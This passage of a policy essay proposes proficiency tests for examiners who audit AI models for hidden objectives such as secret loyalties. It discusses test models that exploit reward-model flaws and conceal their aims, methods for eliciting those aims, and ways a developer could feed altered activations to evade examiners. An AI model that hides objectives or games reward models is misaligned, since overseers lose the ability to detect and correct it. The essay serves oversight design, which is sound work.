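The organiser would be slow to detect this from the scores. Suppose State B's laboratory finds nine of the ten objectives planted by its compatriots and five of the ten planted by others. If the laboratory were equally good at finding both, at least nine of its 14 successes would still be on its compatriots' models about 7% of the time by chance. Such a result would be suspicious, but not strong enough evidence to accuse a government of cheating.

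Removing the advantage beforehand would be safer. Three laboratories from politically opposed states could each build four of the 12 models in a round, and the secretariat could check and mix them. The organiser would not count a laboratory's results on models built in its own country, so laboratories from those three states would be marked on eight models instead of 12. They would need more rounds to establish a low rate of false accusations, but they could still take part in every round.

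This wouldn't stop State B from building models designed to make State A's examiners fail. To prevent that, the secretariat would need to check each model's quality before the round, including whether it still behaves like an intact model. It could also release the models and their training data afterwards, so that any laboratory that failed could look for signs of rigging. This would make the test much easier to trust, but examiners could then study the models, so the organiser could not use them again.

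### Replacing models that examiners have seen

One of the best-known test models is already public. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are openly available, to rebuild the model that exploits flaws in reward models, and released it with its training data. They also identified a numbered feature, in a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, that is active when the model exploits a flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. An examiner who had read their post could look up that feature and appear to have discovered the model's objective through skill at reading its internals.

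The researchers released the model so that others could develop auditing methods on it, and examiners preparing for a test also need models to practice on. A treaty body would only have to keep its test models separate from them.

A replacement model built to roughly the same recipe may not be equally difficult to examine. Researchers had tried two indirect ways of getting the original model to reveal its objective. It revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text that described "the assistant" in the third person. Both methods almost always failed on the replica, whose builders had used a different base model and simplified part of the training. A treaty body that swapped one model for the other between rounds would, perhaps without noticing, have made the test harder for examiners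 who relied on those methods.

The organiser should therefore expect to build new models for every round, or 24 a year at two rounds of 12. It could hold back a few from release and give them to new applicants in later rounds, to check whether the difficulty had changed. Examiners would work on the organiser's computers and could not take the weights with them. They could still describe a model to colleagues, so the organiser should use scores on reused models only to compare rounds, not to grade applicants.

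Canada's AI Safety Institute has proposed a similar balance for evaluations in general. In a piece that UK AISI summarises, it argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details that could enable misuse or contaminate data. The organiser of a proficiency test could publish the marking rules and planting methods in advance, and the answers only after the round.

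### Examining a model on its owner's premises

Chemical samples can be sent to laboratories abroad, but State B's company would almost certainly refuse to let its model weights leave the country, so the examiners would probably have to go where the weights are kept.

Illinois legislators have considered a milder version of this problem. Under the General Assembly's earlier text of the act, auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, but the company may make them read on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the signed act gives auditors access to unredacted versions of what the company publishes. These rules are sensible for reading documents, but examining a model requires a computer, which the company would control.

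The company could use that control to supply altered activations, or to see which prompts the examiner ran and infer what the examiner suspected. The treaty organisation could bring its own sealed computers, but the company might worry that those computers would store the weights. Alternatively, the organisation could run a small reference model on the company's computers and check that its activations matched known values. This would catch crude tampering, but software that recognised the reference model could alter only the disputed model's activations.

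Secrecy also makes it harder to document a finding. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up about 1.3 megabytes, and those for a 1,000-token briefing about 1.3 gigabytes. A company could reasonably fear that if an examiner took away thousands of files of these activations, they would help a competitor imitate its model. But if the examiner left the files with the company, the company could delete them, and nobody could check the report.

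The files could instead stay on site, in a store that opens only with keys from both the company and the treaty organisation. The examiner would leave with the report and a cryptographic hash of the files. If State B disputed the finding, another examiner could visit, use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the files, and repeat the analysis. A company could still destroy the store to obstruct this, so the treaty should make that a breach in itself.

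Examiners who work on site also lose the anonymity that OPCW laboratories have, because the company would see them arrive. State B could then put pressure on them or their employers. To avoid this, the treaty organisation's technicians could go instead and run instructions from examiners whose names State B did not know. This would be slower, and the technicians would have to check that the results they sent back did not reveal too much about the weights. The delay may be worthwhile when an examiner's home government depends on State B for trade or security.

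The proficiency test should impose the same restrictions as whichever arrangement the treaty uses. An examiner who passed with unlimited computing power and their own software might do much worse in a locked room with a slow connection and no notes.

### Who should be allowed to examine?

Government laboratories are the obvious applicants. More than half of the 29 laboratories the OPCW lists as designated have a military or defence body in their names, and rival states have still shared one testing scheme. A government laboratory can handle secrets and doesn't need commercial clients. But it answers to a government that may be a party to the dispute, so the treaty organisation should never assign a case between State A and State B to a laboratory from either state.

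The most experienced examiners may work for AI companies rather than governments. Anthropic, for example, sells models and has published both the replica and the natural language autoencoders that helped investigators explain the original model's habits. An employee of State B's company could not examine that company's model impartially. An employee of a competitor would be little better, since the competitor would gain from a guilty finding and perhaps from seeing how the model works.

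The American laws contain some useful rules. The earlier Illinois text bars an auditor and a company from having a financial interest in each other. CalMatters' text of the California registry law bars auditors from evaluating their own work. It also bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit in the previous 12 months.

California is less strict about the jobs auditors take later. An earlier version of its bill would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Under that rule, an examiner could clear State B's model and join the company the following week. A treaty body should adopt the 12-month ban and compensate examiners for it, because good examiners might otherwise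 refuse the work.

It should also pay for the examination itself. Both Illinois's earlier text and the California law on verification organisations let the company pay its assessor if the fee doesn't depend on the result. But an assessor that wants the company to hire it again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Strict rules could leave too few examiners. University groups would help, though some may depend on a company for funding or computing time. The treaty organisation could also recruit company researchers for terms of several years, after they had sold any shares in AI companies.

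Researchers who stayed at companies could still take the proficiency tests, without becoming eligible for real cases. Their scores would help the treaty body judge whether other examiners failed because they lacked skill or because the tools were inadequate. If the best company teams also missed an objective, a government laboratory's failure to find it would probably not be due to incompetence.

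### What a designation should cover, and for how long

A designation should state what the examiner has shown they can do, in enough detail for State B to see whether the designation applies to its model. The following terms are one possibility.

| Term | Example | When the examiner would need another test |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Language models with up to 100 billion weights, built like the test models | The disputed model is much larger or has a different design |
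| Behaviour | Loyalty to a government | The complaint concerns something else, such as a hidden ability |
| Access | Weights at a secure site, with an earlier version for comparison | The company has no earlier version |
| Methods | Named probes, steering methods and activation oracles | The examiner wants to rely on a new tool |
| People | A named team of four | Two of the four have left |

Such narrow terms may leave nobody qualified when a dispute arises, especially if State B's company has invented a new kind of model. The treaty organisation could then hold a special test before the examination, but it would need models of the new design to plant objectives in, and only State B's company might have them. The treaty should therefore require developers to supply a small model of each new design when they start selling it, before anyone has accused them.

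Designations also need to expire. OPCW laboratories normally take a test every calendar year, although the chemistry changes slowly. An early draft of California's law on AI verification organisations would have made designations renewable every three years. According to CalMatters, the enacted law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly in light of new technology, and the organisations to report on their methods every year. Three years would be too long for an examiner of model internals, because new methods appear quickly. Introspection adapters and natural language autoencoders both appeared in 2026, a year after the auditing game whose test model the replica copied.

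One year seems a reasonable limit for a designation, with an earlier review if researchers show that a developer can defeat one of the examiner's methods. A designation that is valid when an examination starts should stay valid until the examination ends. Otherwise, State B could delay access to the weights until the designation expired.

A treaty body could also borrow California's grounds for suspension, which include poor documentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. A security lapse by an examiner with access to a company's weights could do more damage than a bad grade, and a proficiency test wouldn't reveal the lapse.

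### Why governments might accept the test

Governments would find it easiest to agree on a test before a dispute, when none would know whether it would accuse or be accused. Each would have reason to want examiners who don't miss a model's loyalties or report ones that don't exist. Accepting that a laboratory has passed also commits a government to very little, whereas accepting a finding could lead to sanctions.

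State B also has a commercial reason to take part. If its company sells models abroad, foreign ministries will want some assurance that the models are safe to use. Without qualified examiners from other countries, buyers would have to rely on the company's word or on an evaluation by State A. They would be more reassured by a report that found no problems and came from examiners whom State A had also accepted.

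Each government could enter its own laboratories in the tests and help build the models used in them. In a dispute, each side could strike some laboratories from the designated list before the treaty organisation chose two. If the list had 20 laboratories and each side could strike five, at least ten would remain. A government that had used its strikes would find it harder to complain later that the examiners were biased.

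### Why they might still reject the results

Membership could be the first obstacle. If the existing network ran the tests, China could object, with some justification, that the United States and its partners had designed them without it. Chinese laboratories would have to help write the marking rules and build some of the models, as well as take the tests. They already help run the OPCW's tests.

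Governments may also worry about what their rivals could learn from the tests. Suppose every laboratory in a round missed the objectives planted by distillation. Examiners would need to know this to improve, but a government that wanted to hide a loyalty would learn which method to use. The OPCW takes less risk when it publishes which chemicals its laboratories missed, because a government can choose how to train a model but cannot easily change what a nerve agent breaks down into.

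The organiser could limit this problem by not publishing such results until examiners had better tools. That would not solve it, because State B's laboratory would know which objectives it had missed and might tell its government. The treaty organisation would have to decide whether better examiners were worth the help the tests gave to cheats. They probably would be, since a capable government can already try the published tools on its own models in private.

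Some governments might enter a mediocre team in the tests and keep their best examiners for intelligence work, to avoid revealing how much they can detect. The treaty body would then have weaker examiners. It could reduce the problem by giving real cases only to laboratories with good grades, so that governments that hold back their best people would have less influence.

State B could object to an unfavorable finding on the grounds that the examiners had shown their competence only on artificial models. It might also reject the finding for reasons unrelated to their competence, much as Russia continued to dispute the Salisbury case.

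Governments could try a pilot round before negotiating a treaty. A few laboratories from the network and from China could build models for one another and keep the grades confidential. The pilot would mainly test whether graders from rival countries gave the same marks to the same reports. If they couldn't agree when they had the answer key and nothing was at stake, they would be very unlikely to agree about State B's model.
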